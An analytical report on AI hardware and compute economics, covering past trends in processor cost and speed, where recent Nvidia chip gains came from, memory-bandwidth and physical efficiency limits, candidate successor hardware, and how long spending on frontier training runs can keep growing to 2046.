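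These results depend heavily on the type of work. Coyle and Hampton used tests of both how fast a processor finishes one task and how many tasks it completes in a given time. Between 2005 and 2022, the cost of computation fell by a factor of 21 to 28 when a processor could work on many tasks at once, but by a factor of only 3 to 6 for a single task.

*A Berkeley View of Systems Challenges for AI* (Stoica, Song and colleagues, 2017) forecast that CPU performance would take two decades, until 2037, to double. Patterson was a co-author, so this is probably the same estimate as the one in his textbook, not independent support for it. The forecast already looks much too pessimistic for processors working on many tasks at once. Coyle and Hampton estimate that the computation a dollar buys for such work doubled every six to seven years between 2015 and 2022. The forecast is harder to dismiss for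 single tasks. Results on one single-task test improved too little to rule out no change, and on the other, each unit of computation became more expensive. However, these are changes in cost, and a processor's speed can rise faster or slower than the cost of computation falls.

Stoica and colleagues were more accurate in claiming that designing processors for particular kinds of work, as Google had done with its first TPU, was the only way left to keep improving performance, cost and energy use.

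### AI chips since 2023

Performance per dollar has recently grown much faster for AI chips, by an average of 49% a year from 2023 to 2025 in Epoch AI's series. At that rate, computation becomes ten times cheaper in just under six years, half the time Grace found. Epoch AI's data aren't a direct continuation of the older GPU data, because they cover only AI chips and are adjusted for the length of the numbers the chips use.

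Most of the growth came from the switch to Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. The company's H100 and its close relative, the H200, gave only about 25% more performance per dollar at the end of 2025 than at the start of 2023. Blackwell chips were much better value, and their share of spending in Epoch AI's data rose from about 20% in the last quarter of 2024 to about 79% a year later.

We can't estimate how often such changes will come, or how large they will be, from a series that contains only one. The measured growth rate also depends on the starting quarter. Performance per dollar grew about 40% a year from the first quarter of 2023 to the last quarter of 2025, but about 48% a year if we start one quarter later, because the average had dipped by then.

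Profit margins also complicate the series. Google's TPU v6e offers about 2.5 times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's GB300, but Epoch AI prices the TPU at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while Nvidia's price includes a large profit. If competition forced Nvidia to charge less, performance per dollar would jump without any improvement in the chip. In a short series, this one-time jump would look much like technical progress.

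A longer comparison gives some support for the fast rate. The GB300 delivers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as the P100 did in 2016, which is also growth of 49% a year. But this compares only two Nvidia products, and performance per dollar in Coyle and Hampton's much broader sample grew less than half as fast during most of the same period.

The older record is a good reason not to project a short-term trend over two decades. Someone in 1985 who extended the trend of the previous ten years would have expected computation to become about 75 times cheaper by 2005, but it became 740,000 times cheaper. Someone who did the same in 2005 would have overestimated the improvement that followed. Grace's rate would give a 46-fold improvement over twenty years and Epoch AI's about 2,900-fold, although the two estimates are only eight years apart.

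### More researchers for each doubling

Even while Moore's law held, chip makers needed more and more research to keep up with it. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimates that doubling the density of transistors now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. That means research effort grew by 6% to 7% a year over about 45 years, and each doubling took about 14% more researchers than the one before. If the effort needed kept rising at this rate but the number of researchers stopped growing, ten more doublings would take more than forty years, rather than the twenty they would once have taken.

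Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short comment on an earlier version of this work, questions whether needing more people to double chip density means ideas are getting harder to find. After 25 doublings, a chip is about 32 million times as dense as at the start. The next doubling adds as much density as all the earlier ones together, so it is hardly surprising that it takes more people.

This is a fair objection to the word "harder", but it makes little difference to a forecast of growth rates, because the industry has needed more researchers to complete each doubling on schedule, however large a step it is. Moore's law was partly a result of growing research budgets, and its future depends on them as well as on physics.

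### Which span was fastest

The table gives the improvement over each span. The energy figures come from theory because these sources contain no measured energy series. The 4004 used about five millionths of a joule per instruction, but its simple instructions are not comparable with a modern chip's. Under perfect Dennard scaling, the energy per switch falls by a factor of about 2.8 each time density doubles. If the voltage stays fixed, it falls by a factor of only 1.4.

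| Measure | 1965–1985 | 1985–2005 | 2005–2025 | Source and main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | about 33,000 times | about 850 times | about 8 times by 2016 | First figure is Moore's forecast, not a count; the others use the 1971–2010 average and the 2016 chip from González and Hennessy and Patterson, and omit AI chips |
| Speed of a single processor | about 150 times | at least 1,200 times | probably under 10 times | Hennessy and Patterson; rates are rounded, and the last span is a rough estimate |
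| Clock frequency | about 8 times | about 220 times | about 2 times by 2020 | Nordhaus, typical machines of the 1960s, 1980s and 2000–2006; ImperialViolet for 2020, which is one programmer's recollection |
| Fall in cost of computation | about 330 times | about 740,000 times | about 10 times for processors and 70 times for GPUs, both by 2022 | Nordhaus, who joins several tests; Coyle and Hampton, whose prices are patchy and whose GPU data start in 2006 |
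| Fall in energy per operation | no comparable figure | up to 33,000 times in theory | up to 32 times in theory, from shrinking alone | Formula from Hennessy, assuming that density doubles every two years; not measured |

Processor speed, clock frequency and cost improved fastest from 1985 to 2005, and energy efficiency probably did too. Transistor numbers grew fastest from 1965 to 1985, if Moore's early forecast of yearly doubling was about right. The most recent span had the slowest improvement on every measure with figures for all three spans. Including the gains Epoch AI reports since 2023 would raise the 70-fold figure for GPUs to perhaps 180-fold, which doesn't change the order.

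Machine learning still did best in the slowest span, partly because a neural network's calculations can run in parallel, so Amdahl's law limits it much less than it limits most programs. Researchers could move this work to GPUs, and later to chips built for it, just when ordinary programs stopped getting faster automatically.

Machine learning also benefited late from the earlier boom in computing. Dean estimated that neural networks needed about a million times the computing power available in 1990. By Nordhaus's figures, computation became about 18,000 times cheaper between 1990 and 2005. GPUs then added a speedup that Raina and colleagues measured at 12 to 72 times. Multiplying the two gives an improvement of between 200,000 and 1.3 million times, close to Dean's estimate. This rough calculation mixes cost with speed, but it suggests that most of the computing power behind the 2012 breakthrough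 came from the general improvement in computers before 2005.

After that breakthrough, money mattered more than better chips, as Hernandez and Brown's estimates for 2012 to 2018 show. Training runs in 2012 were so small that developers could go on to use far more chips for longer. Developers in 2026 start with far larger budgets, so they have much less room to make up for slow chips this way.

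## How AI chips still get faster, and what could replace them

AI chips kept improving quickly after ordinary processors slowed down, and surprisingly little of that improvement came from smaller transistors. Whether developers can rely on better chips instead of bigger budgets depends on where the recent gains came from and how much more improvement each source can provide.

### Where a thousandfold gain came from

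*Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023) compares two Nvidia graphics chips, the K20X from 2012 and the H100, released about ten years later. The K20X could do at most about 4 trillion operations a second, and the H100 about 4,000 trillion. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) adds the newer B200, which reaches 20,000 trillion. Dally is Nvidia's chief scientist, so the speeds and the estimates of how much each factor contributed both come from the vendor. The last column below gives each factor's share of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

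| Source of the gain | K20X to H100 | K20X to B200 | Share of the gain to the B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter numbers | 16 times | 32 times | 41% |
| Instructions that do more work | 12.5 times | 12.5 times | 30% |
| Smaller transistors | 2.5 times | 3 times | 13% |
| Skipping zeros | 2 times | 2 times | 8% |
| Two chips in one package | none | 2 times | 8% |
| All together | 1,000 times | 4,800 times | 100% |

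Shorter numbers help so much because the chip multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other, as in long multiplication on paper. Two 16-bit numbers need 256 small products and two 8-bit numbers need only 64, so halving the length cuts the energy by a factor of about four. Dally (2026), in a talk in the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, credited the steps from 32 bits to 16, 8 and 4 with gains of four, four and "almost" four. Those gains multiply to nearly 64, but he claims a total of 32. The lower figure fits the chips better, since the B200's speed only doubles from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers.

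The second factor comes from doing more arithmetic with each instruction. A GPU uses about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) to fetch and decode an instruction and collect the numbers it needs. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers and adding a third takes only 1.5 picojoules, so overhead used to take 95% of the energy. In 2017 Nvidia added an instruction that multiplies two four-by-four matrices and adds the result to another. It does 128 multiplications and additions for 110 picojoules, plus the same 30 of overhead. The energy for each operation falls from 15.8 picojoules to 1.1, a factor of 14, which is close to the 12.5 that Dally claims. Nvidia calls the circuits that do this "tensor cores".

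To let the chip skip zeros, developers set the two least important of every four weights to zero and then retrain the network to make up for the loss. The chip multiplies only the remaining two, which doubles the speed, but only for networks prepared this way. The last factor comes from giving the buyer twice the silicon, which is hardly an improvement in chips. The B200 consists of two chips, each as large as the manufacturing equipment can print.

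The split also leaves out a rise in power use. Dally puts the gain in energy efficiency at 1,250-fold, a quarter of the gain in speed, so the B200 draws about four times as much power as the K20X. The second chip accounts for a factor of two, and the other factor of two must be among the gains he credits to better design.

### Which gains are left

Improving the matrix instruction further would make GPUs only slightly more efficient. Dally says its overhead is down to about 11% in the GPUs Nvidia sells now, so removing all of it would make them only about 12% more efficient. Nvidia can put more chips in a package, but each one costs money and uses power.

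Nvidia made neural networks work with 4-bit numbers, even though the 16 values that 4 bits allow seem too few. Most weights lie close to zero, so the 16 values cover only that range, and the chip rounds outliers to the nearest end of it. Each group of 16 numbers also has its own 8-bit scale, which brings the total to 4.5 bits per number. Dally claims that choosing the range well makes 4 bits almost as accurate as 6.

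Dally thinks that Nvidia can go well below 4 bits, and that even one bit is no hard limit, because compression can store some symbols in less than a bit on average. That would save memory, but it is less clear that it would make multiplication more efficient. He also suggests storing the logarithm of each number, which turns multiplication into addition. Addition then becomes harder, but a network usually adds up thousands of products at a time, and the chip could convert the total once at the end. With 4 bits, the largest rounding error would be 9%, compared with 13% for floating-point numbers. Dally admits that logarithmic numbers have had little commercial success because floating-point numbers are nearly as good.

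In 2024 he expected better number formats, more skipping of zeros and less movement of data to make hardware about ten times more efficient, a modest forecast next to the 1,250-fold gain of the previous twelve years. By 2026 he was saying the easy gains were gone but there was room for "a bunch of doublings".

### Fairer measures of progress

Journalists named the thousandfold gain "Huang's law" after Nvidia's chief executive, and Merritt, in *Heeding Huang's Law*, reports on Nvidia's blog that Dally expects it to continue. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, object that the thousandfold figure mixes speeds on numbers of different lengths. A 4-bit operation does less than a 16-bit one, and the numbers cannot keep getting shorter. Their growth curve for Nvidia's data-centre GPUs from 2007 to 2025 shows speed on 16-bit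 numbers rising 62% a year, or about 130-fold in ten years, which is far short of a thousandfold.

Rahman (2024), in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, found growth of only 36% a year for 16-bit arithmetic, or about 22-fold in ten years. The disagreement with Del Sozzo and colleagues is mostly about tensor cores, which Rahman counts separately and they treat as the next step in the same series, because customers use them for the same work. Their approach better describes what buyers got. Rahman's lower rate may be the safer guide to the next twenty years, since the jump to tensor cores has already happened.

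Epoch AI reports that the recent GB300 has 200 times the performance of the 2016 P100 and 37 times the performance per dollar. These figures also correct for the length of the numbers, by multiplying operations per second by the number of bits in each number. A chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long therefore gets the same score.

As a rough check, Dally's chart shows the B200 as 943 times as fast as the P100. The B200 uses numbers a quarter as long, and skipping zeros doubles its speed. Dividing by four for the shorter numbers and by two for the skipped zeros leaves a factor of 118. The GB300 is faster than the B200.

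These figures may still include some of the gain from using shorter numbers. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that the B300, the GPU generation used in the GB300, does 3.1 times as many 4-bit operations as 8-bit ones, although halving the length of the numbers normally only doubles the speed. If Epoch AI scored the GB300 on its 4-bit speed, a comparison at 8 bits would reduce the 200 to about 130 and the 37 to about 24. Growth per dollar since 2016 would then be about 42% a year instead of 49%.

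### Why memory lags behind

A GPU can reach its peak speed only if data arrives as fast as it can process it. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that memory bandwidth, the rate at which a GPU can read data from its main memory, doubled every 3.4 years. It grew about eightfold in ten years, while arithmetic speed grew about 130-fold. As a result, the number of operations a GPU has to do on each byte it reads to keep its arithmetic units busy rose from 29 on the P100 to about 290 on the H100.

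The reason is partly physical. A smaller transistor needs less energy to switch, but a wire of a given length needs about as much energy as before. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) found that the capacitance of each centimetre of wire hardly changed between 2007 and 2022. (CMOS is the standard kind of transistor circuit in digital chips.) By their figures, a 16-bit operation takes about 0.15 picojoules and reading a single bit from main memory takes about 5, so fetching one 16-bit number uses as much energy as about 500 operations on it. Data also enters a chip mostly at its edges, and doubling a chip's width and height quadruples the area for arithmetic but only doubles the length of the edges.

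Chip makers responded with high-bandwidth memory, which stacks memory chips and connects them to the processor through very wide data paths, according to SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall*. The P100, the first Nvidia data-centre GPU to use it, had more than twice the bandwidth of its best predecessor. But this memory is expensive. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*, memory rose from about half of the component cost of AI chips at the start of 2024 to about two-thirds at the end of 2025.

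The gap looks even wider per dollar. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that 16-bit speed per dollar grew 41% a year, before adjusting for inflation, but bandwidth per dollar grew only 8%. Over twenty years, those rates would multiply speed per dollar by more than 900 and bandwidth per dollar by less than five.

How much this matters depends on what the chip is doing. When a language model reads a question, it can process all the tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, so the chip uses each weight many times after fetching it. Training reuses weights in much the same way. But the model writes its answer one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read every weight again.

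An H100 reads 3.4 trillion bytes a second from memory. To produce each token for a single user, a model with 70 billion parameters stored as 8-bit numbers must read all 70 billion bytes, which takes about a fiftieth of a second and limits that user to at most 49 tokens a second. Each token needs about 140 billion operations, which keeps the arithmetic units busy for about 0.3% of the time, so a chip with ten times the arithmetic speed and the same memory would be no faster for this user.

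Companies get around this by serving many users together, so that the chip uses each weight for all of them. The chip must still read a separate record of each user's conversation, and larger groups get slower answers. Reasoning models and AI agents make the delay worse because they write long chains of text before they finish. Dally says that Nvidia's current chips can give one user about 250 tokens a second. He would like to reach 2,500 to 5,000, but adding more arithmetic capacity won't achieve that.

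Chips running a large model also have to exchange data. The H100's links to other GPUs carry 0.9 trillion bytes a second, about a quarter of the rate at which it can read its own memory. Electrical signals fade with distance, so Nvidia packs 72 GPUs into one cabinet to keep the cables short. In training, some steps must also wait for earlier ones, however many chips the developer owns. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimates that these delays would not limit training runs until they reach at least 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, thousands of times the size of today's largest runs.

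All this keeps real performance below the peak. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* reports that training uses between 20% and 70% of a chip's peak speed. Better software can recover some of the unused speed. In the six months after the H100's first results on an industry benchmark, Nvidia's programmers made the same chip 2.5 to 3 times as fast, according to Dally.

Memory may also be catching up. From the H100 to the B200, 8-bit arithmetic became 2.5 times as fast, while memory became 2.4 times as fast and the links between chips twice as fast. Shorter numbers also take less time to move. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents has recently grown faster than its raw computing capacity, which suggests that chip makers are putting more of their effort into moving data faster.

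### How far present transistors can go

The most basic limit comes from heat. In 1961 Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least a certain amount of energy:

**minimum energy = Boltzmann's constant × temperature × ln 2**

Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, a minimum known as Landauer's limit. No practical transistor could work at this level, because random thermal motion would keep flipping its bits. Ho and colleagues estimate that a reliable switch needs between 3 × 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁸ joules and that a 4-bit operation needs between 30 and 3,000 switches.

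They add the energy used in the wires, which depends on the wires' length, their capacitance and the square of the voltage. Since nobody knows the best achievable value for any of these, they draw values at random from a wide range for each and look at the spread of results. Their central estimate is that the present kind of transistor could make chips about 207 times as efficient as the H100. Ho and colleagues give a range of 50 to 1,000 times in their summary of the work.

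By the central estimate, efficiency can double fewer than eight more times before it reaches the limit. It has doubled about every 2.7 years since 2000, and at that pace it would reach the limit around 2044. The efficiency of Nvidia's best data-centre GPUs has improved faster, by 55% a year for 16-bit work, and at that pace they would reach the limit around 2035.

The limit also sets a minimum cost for computing. An H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023, and Ho and colleagues' figures put the electricity to run it for five years at about $3,000. If chips became free, the total cost would fall by a factor of 11. If free chips were also 207 times as efficient, it would fall by a factor of about 2,300, and no further unless electricity became cheaper. Performance per dollar has recently grown 49% a year, which would multiply it by 2,900 over twenty years. Sustaining that growth until 2046 would therefore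 require chips that cost almost nothing and work near the limits of physics.

The industry has not planned for anything like this. Ho and colleagues cite the 2022 edition of the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, in which engineers in the field forecast that the spacing between transistor gates will fall from 48 nanometres to 38 by 2037. If transistors shrank by the same proportion in both directions, 1.6 times as many would fit on a chip after fifteen years, compared with about 180 times as many at the old pace of Moore's law. The engineers also expect the voltage to fall only from about 0.7 volts today to 0.6. Together, these changes would make the wires about 1.7 times as efficient.

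Most of the 207-fold gain would have to come from elsewhere. Ho and colleagues calculate that the H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it does in a clock cycle. Even if only a third of those transistors serve that purpose, that is about ten times as many as a bare multiplier needs. A small test chip that Dally describes, an example of a leaner design, does 95.6 trillion 4-bit operations per joule, compared with about 13 trillion for the B300, although the test chip excludes the large external memory that a GPU needs. It reaches this efficiency at its lowest voltage, where it presumably also runs slowest. At that speed, matching one B300 would take about 45,000 copies, with roughly four times as much silicon.

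Engineers can also stack transistors and whole chips instead of shrinking them. This shortens the wires between memory and processor, but a stack has less surface area to release heat. Dally expects diminishing returns from new manufacturing methods and larger gains from better design.

Forecasts based on transistor limits can be misleading. Epoch AI's earlier forecast, *Predicting GPU Performance*, assumed that transistors could get no smaller than about the size of a silicon atom. It predicted that GPUs would stop improving between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 32-bit numbers. According to Dally, the H100's tensor cores have already reached 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, using a shortened version of the 32-bit format and skipping zeros.

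*Predicting GPU performance* based its forecast on 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. It found that transistor size and the number of cores explained almost all progress in that data, which seems to contradict Dally. But it measured ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, so it left out the shorter number formats and matrix instructions that accounted for most of the gain Dally described. Its forecast may still be right for 32-bit arithmetic.

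### Six possible successors

Other kinds of hardware could avoid some of these limits, so Ho and colleagues leave analogue, optical, in-memory and reversible computing out of their estimate. None of these is part of today's market for large-scale AI. The 24 chips in Epoch AI's price data are all digital electronic processors. Dally, who works for the leading maker of today's AI chips, considers non-silicon computing not yet competitive, according to a summary published with his 2026 talk.

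A successor to today's AI chips has to reduce the movement of data as well as the energy used for multiplication. In one of Nvidia's experimental accelerators, arithmetic used 47% of the energy, and moving and storing data used the rest. If a new device did the arithmetic using no energy, the whole chip would still use a little over half as much energy as before.

In-memory analogue computing tries to do calculations where the weights are stored, so that the weights don't have to move. It stores each weight as the conductance of a tiny device, a measure of how easily current flows through the device. The inputs arrive as voltages. By Ohm's law, the current through each device is its voltage times its conductance, and currents that flow into the same wire add up. A grid of these devices can therefore multiply a whole matrix by a list of inputs in one step.

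It is difficult to get precise results from these devices. The sum of 256 products of 4-bit numbers can be as large as 57,600, which takes 16 bits to write exactly. Measuring a current that accurately takes a lot of energy, so designers accept rounding errors, and noise and drift in the devices add more. Training is harder still because it changes the weights constantly, and many of these devices are slow to rewrite or wear out, so their first large use would probably be running trained models.

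Optical computing represents numbers by the brightness or phase of light. The light passes through components that scale and combine it, and the output is the product of a matrix and the inputs. Light can carry many signals at once and loses little energy on the way. But lasers, modulators and detectors have to convert the data to light and back, and memory remains electronic. Optical components also take up far more room than transistors, because the infrared light they use has a wavelength of about 1,500 nanometres, around thirty times the spacing of transistor gates. Light is better suited to carrying data between chips than to computing, and Nvidia's switches already support optical cables.

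Superconducting circuits carry current without resistance at temperatures a few degrees above absolute zero, and their switches need very little energy. At 4 kelvin, Landauer's minimum is 75 times lower than at room temperature, but even a perfect refrigerator needs 74 joules of work to remove each joule of heat, which brings the total back to the room-temperature minimum. Real refrigerators need several times more work. Superconducting circuits can still save energy by operating closer to the minimum and losing less in the wires. Their main weakness is that nobody has made superconducting memory nearly as dense as ordinary memory.

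Reversible computing avoids Landauer's limit by never erasing information. The circuit can then recover most of the energy in its electric charge instead of turning it into heat, but it has to move the charge slowly. The energy lost per operation falls roughly in proportion to the speed. If a reversible chip ran at a tenth of the speed and used a tenth of the energy per operation, it would take ten of them to do the work of one H100. They would save $2,700 of electricity over five years, but the extra chips would cost $270,000 at the H100's price. Reversible computing makes sense only if chips become very cheap compared with electricity. That could happen by the 2040s, but as a result of progress in ordinary chips.

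In probabilistic computing, thermal noise makes each basic element flip at random between 0 and 1, and a control signal sets how often it is 1. Connected elements can draw random samples from complicated distributions, a task that takes many operations on a digital chip. This would help today's language models little, because nearly all their work is matrix multiplication, with one random choice for each token. Probabilistic chips would need a competing kind of model that depends on sampling, and researchers have little reason to develop one while the chips are scarce. Hooker calls this dependence of research on available hardware the "hardware lottery."

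Quantum computers store information in qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1. Describing the state of 50 qubits takes about 10¹⁵ numbers, but measuring them gives only 50 bits. A quantum program has to make wrong answers cancel out before the measurement, and researchers know how to do this for only some problems. Machine learning is a difficult case because it depends on large amounts of ordinary data, and loading a trillion examples takes about a trillion steps on any machine.

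For general search problems, a quantum computer needs only the square root of the usual number of steps. If it does 100,000 steps a second and a large GPU cluster does 10¹⁹, the quantum computer would be faster only on searches that would take the cluster more than thirty years. Quantum computers may become valuable for simulating molecules and materials. They could then help machine learning indirectly, by supplying data or better materials for chips, but they would not replace the GPU.

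In-memory computing has the strongest case of the six because it addresses the slowest-improving part of present chips. Digital chips can take a smaller step in the same direction, as Cerebras does by building one processor from an entire silicon wafer so that more of the data stays on it. As designs diverge, operations per second become less useful for comparing them. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* argues that future growth in computing will depend more on which kinds of accelerator succeed than on GPUs continuing their past trend.

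### How long a new kind of hardware takes

In three past cases, it took about twelve or thirteen years for a working demonstration to lead to hardware that the industry designed around. Bell Labs demonstrated the transistor in 1947, and it displaced vacuum tubes in new computers around the end of the 1950s. Jack Kilby built the first integrated circuit in 1958, and Intel put a whole processor on one chip in 1971. Oh and Jung ran a neural network on a graphics card in 2004, AlexNet followed in 2012, and Nvidia's first GPUs with tensor cores came in 2017.

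Graphics chips had a head start because video game sales had already paid for their development. The six candidates have no comparable market. The three historical examples are also all successes, but other efforts failed. IBM gave up on superconducting computers in 1983 after working on them for well over a decade.

Even small changes to existing chips take years. New number formats took three to four years to come into wide use, according to Epoch AI. Dally published a method for removing unneeded connections from networks in 2015, then spent four or five years finding a version that suited a chip. A device that needs its own factories, memory and software is unlikely to come into use any faster.

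A technology that takes thirteen years to go from demonstration to wide use would have to work by 2033 to be widely used by 2046. To affect even half of the period, it would have to be widely used by 2036, so it must have been demonstrated by 2023. A principle discovered in the 2030s would probably come too late. The realistic candidates already exist in laboratories, and the most important evidence over the next few years would be an advantage on a complete task, with memory, conversion and cooling included.

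Chips that could replace Nvidia's also need people to write programs for them. Researchers design their models to run well on Nvidia's chips, which makes every other kind look worse. Dally replied, "Why would we want to?" when someone in his audience asked whether there was a way to break this hardware lottery.

How long new hardware keeps an advantage over GPUs depends on how fast GPUs improve. If the new hardware starts with ten times as much computation per dollar, GPUs improving by 41% a year would catch up in less than seven years, hardly enough time to build factories and win customers. At 10% a year, catching up would take 24 years. Slower GPU improvement would therefore make a change of hardware more likely, though probably late in the twenty-year period. New hardware has the best chance of competing on memory bandwidth. Bandwidth per dollar has improved by only 8% a year, and at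 that rate a tenfold lead would last about thirty years.

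## How long spending on chips can keep growing

Better chips have supplied only about a quarter of the recent growth in training compute, and the rest came from developers spending more. A new kind of hardware would probably arrive late in the period to 2046, so for the next ten years, how long developers' budgets can keep growing may matter more than anything chip designers do.

### How much of the growth developers bought

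On a logarithmic scale, Epoch AI's November 2026 growth rates for training compute (5 times a year) and training costs (3.5 times a year) divide the credit like this:

**share of growth from spending = log 3.5 ÷ log 5 = 0.78**

That leaves 22% for better chips, or a factor of 1.43 a year.

The split is only approximate, because the trends cover different years. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the compute trend is 4 to 6 times a year, and that range alone puts the share from spending anywhere between 70% and 90%. Cost estimates also depend on the period. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that costs had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016. *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months* (Cottier and Rahman, 2024) gives a rate equivalent to 2.8 times a year.

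Comparing cost and compute for the same models avoids this problem. xAI's Grok 4, the largest training run Epoch AI lists, took about 25 times as much compute as OpenAI's GPT-4 (5 × 10²⁶ FLOP against 2 × 10²⁵). Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's data and shows the cost of the most expensive run rising about tenfold between GPT-4 and July 2026. If Grok 4 was also the most expensive run, spending supplied 72% of the growth in compute. Three quarters therefore seems about right, although developers publish little about their recent models.

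These costs are much smaller than the sums developers have to raise, because they include only a share of the chips' price, equal to the share of the chips' working life that the training run takes up. Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) estimates that a system of 100,000 H100s cost $4 billion to $5 billion in 2024, including buildings and networking. If the system lasts four years and a run takes three and a half months, the run costs about $330 million, or one fourteenth of the system's price. Bengio and colleagues put the computing cost of the largest runs at about $500 million in early 2026 and expected the next generation to cost $1 billion to $10 billion.

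### What the industry spends now

The industry's chip purchases have grown more slowly than its largest training runs. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about 6-fold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's sales include its next generation of chips, Rubin. Performance per dollar is rising 49% a year, so 2.5-fold growth in computing power means that spending grows about 70% a year. The largest cloud and internet companies have been raising their capital spending at the same rate.

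If the cost of the largest runs grows 3.5-fold a year while total spending grows 1.7-fold, those runs take up a larger share of the world's chips every year. So far there has been room for this. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, measured by computing power, and that the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half. But if OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, started with 20% between them and quadrupled their computing power every year while the world's total tripled, they would have 40% after two and a half years and more than 80% after five. After that, their computing power could grow only about as fast as chip production.

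The table gives other recent estimates from Epoch AI, mostly from *The finances of AI* and *AI data centers*.

| Quantity | Latest figure | Recent growth | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest known AI data centre | SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, equal to 1.5 million H100s | Record doubles every 7 months | Estimated from satellite images and permits; the database covers about 44% of the world's AI compute |
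| World capital spending on AI | Nearly $1 trillion a year in 2026 | About 70% a year at the largest firms | A projection from May 2026 |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | Nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 | 4 times a year | One company; OpenAI's grows 3 times a year |
| Anthropic's revenue | Over $47 billion a year in May 2026 | About $9 billion a year at the end of 2025 | A short period scaled up to a full year |
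| OpenAI's revenue | Over $25 billion a year in February 2026 | No comparable figure | Scaled up in the same way, and older |

The large firms have paid for most of this spending out of profits from their other businesses, and that source is nearly used up. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, they would have to borrow, sell shares or use up savings to keep increasing their spending.

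### Why this growth cannot last twenty years

Suppose the largest training run costs $1 billion and that cost grows 3.5-fold each year. The largest run would cost $79 trillion after nine years and $276 trillion after ten. The world's annual output is a little over $100 trillion, so the cost of one run would exceed it in the tenth year, even allowing for ordinary economic growth.

The trend would become hard to sustain much sooner than that. After five and a half years, a single training run would cost about $1 trillion, as much as the world now invests in AI in a year, and the hardware for it would cost several times more.

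Slower growth would only delay the problem. At 70% a year, world investment in AI would rise from $1 trillion to a tenth of world output in four or five years. If it then stayed at a tenth, it could grow only as fast as the economy. Spending can therefore keep growing fast only if AI makes the whole economy grow much faster, as Epoch AI also concludes.

### Which limit comes first

Bengio and colleagues consider it technically feasible for training compute to keep growing fivefold a year until about 2030, without fundamental bottlenecks in chip manufacturing or energy. Five years of that growth would give the largest runs about 3,000 times as much compute, but they may be hard to pay for. If costs rose 3.5-fold a year over the same period, a $500 million run would become a $260 billion run. The computing system needed for it would cost trillions of dollars, unless developers were willing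 to train for much longer than a few months.

The largest AI data centres use nearly a gigawatt of power, enough for roughly a million American homes. The power used by the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If that continued for another ten years, the largest site would use as much power as four billion homes. Power may be less of a problem over the next few years. *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*, a second-hand summary of forecasts by the chip analyst Dylan Patel, says that the United States can add 20 gigawatts a year with gas plants, restarted nuclear reactors and grid upgrades. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build, so 20 of them would cost $760 billion, most of what the world now invests in AI in a year. If Patel is right, American developers would run short of money at about the same time as power.

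**Chip factories.** A reader who replied to Nesov calculated growth from the supply of chips instead of from budgets:

**growth in training compute = growth in performance per area of silicon × growth in the area produced × growth in the share used for one run**

For the following three years, the reader estimated annual growth factors of 1.35, 1.65 and 1.5, which multiply to about 3.3. The last two can't stay that high. One run can't use more than all the world's chips. Production could grow quickly because AI chips took up only 5% to 10% of the most advanced capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures chips for Nvidia and others, and could displace other products there. Once they have displaced all they can, further growth will require new factories. For the longer term, the reader expected production to grow 1.3-fold a year and performance 1.2-fold, for a combined 1.56-fold.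 Another reader expected factory capacity to become a problem around 2028. These are informed guesses from 2025, but they don't depend on how long investors will wait for returns.

Patel expects memory, already the most expensive component of AI chips, to run short before processors do. Training also competes for memory with serving paying customers. Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents based on frontier models at once, and chips running agents can't train new models at the same time.

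A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build. At the recent growth rate, the record for computing power at one site rises twelvefold in that time, so a company that wants the largest site on opening day must order one twelve times as powerful as today's record, before it knows how many customers it will have. According to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), a lab that buys too much capacity cuts into its profit margins, while one that buys too little loses customers. Demand outgrew Anthropic's servers, and its paying customers ran into usage limits and outages.

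Because sites take so long to build, announced plans give some warning of a slowdown. Meta's Hyperion should have the computing power of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, about 2.5 times as much as Colossus 2 has now. If the recent trend continued, the largest site would have four times as much as Colossus 2 by then. Another company may still beat Hyperion, but it would have to be building already.

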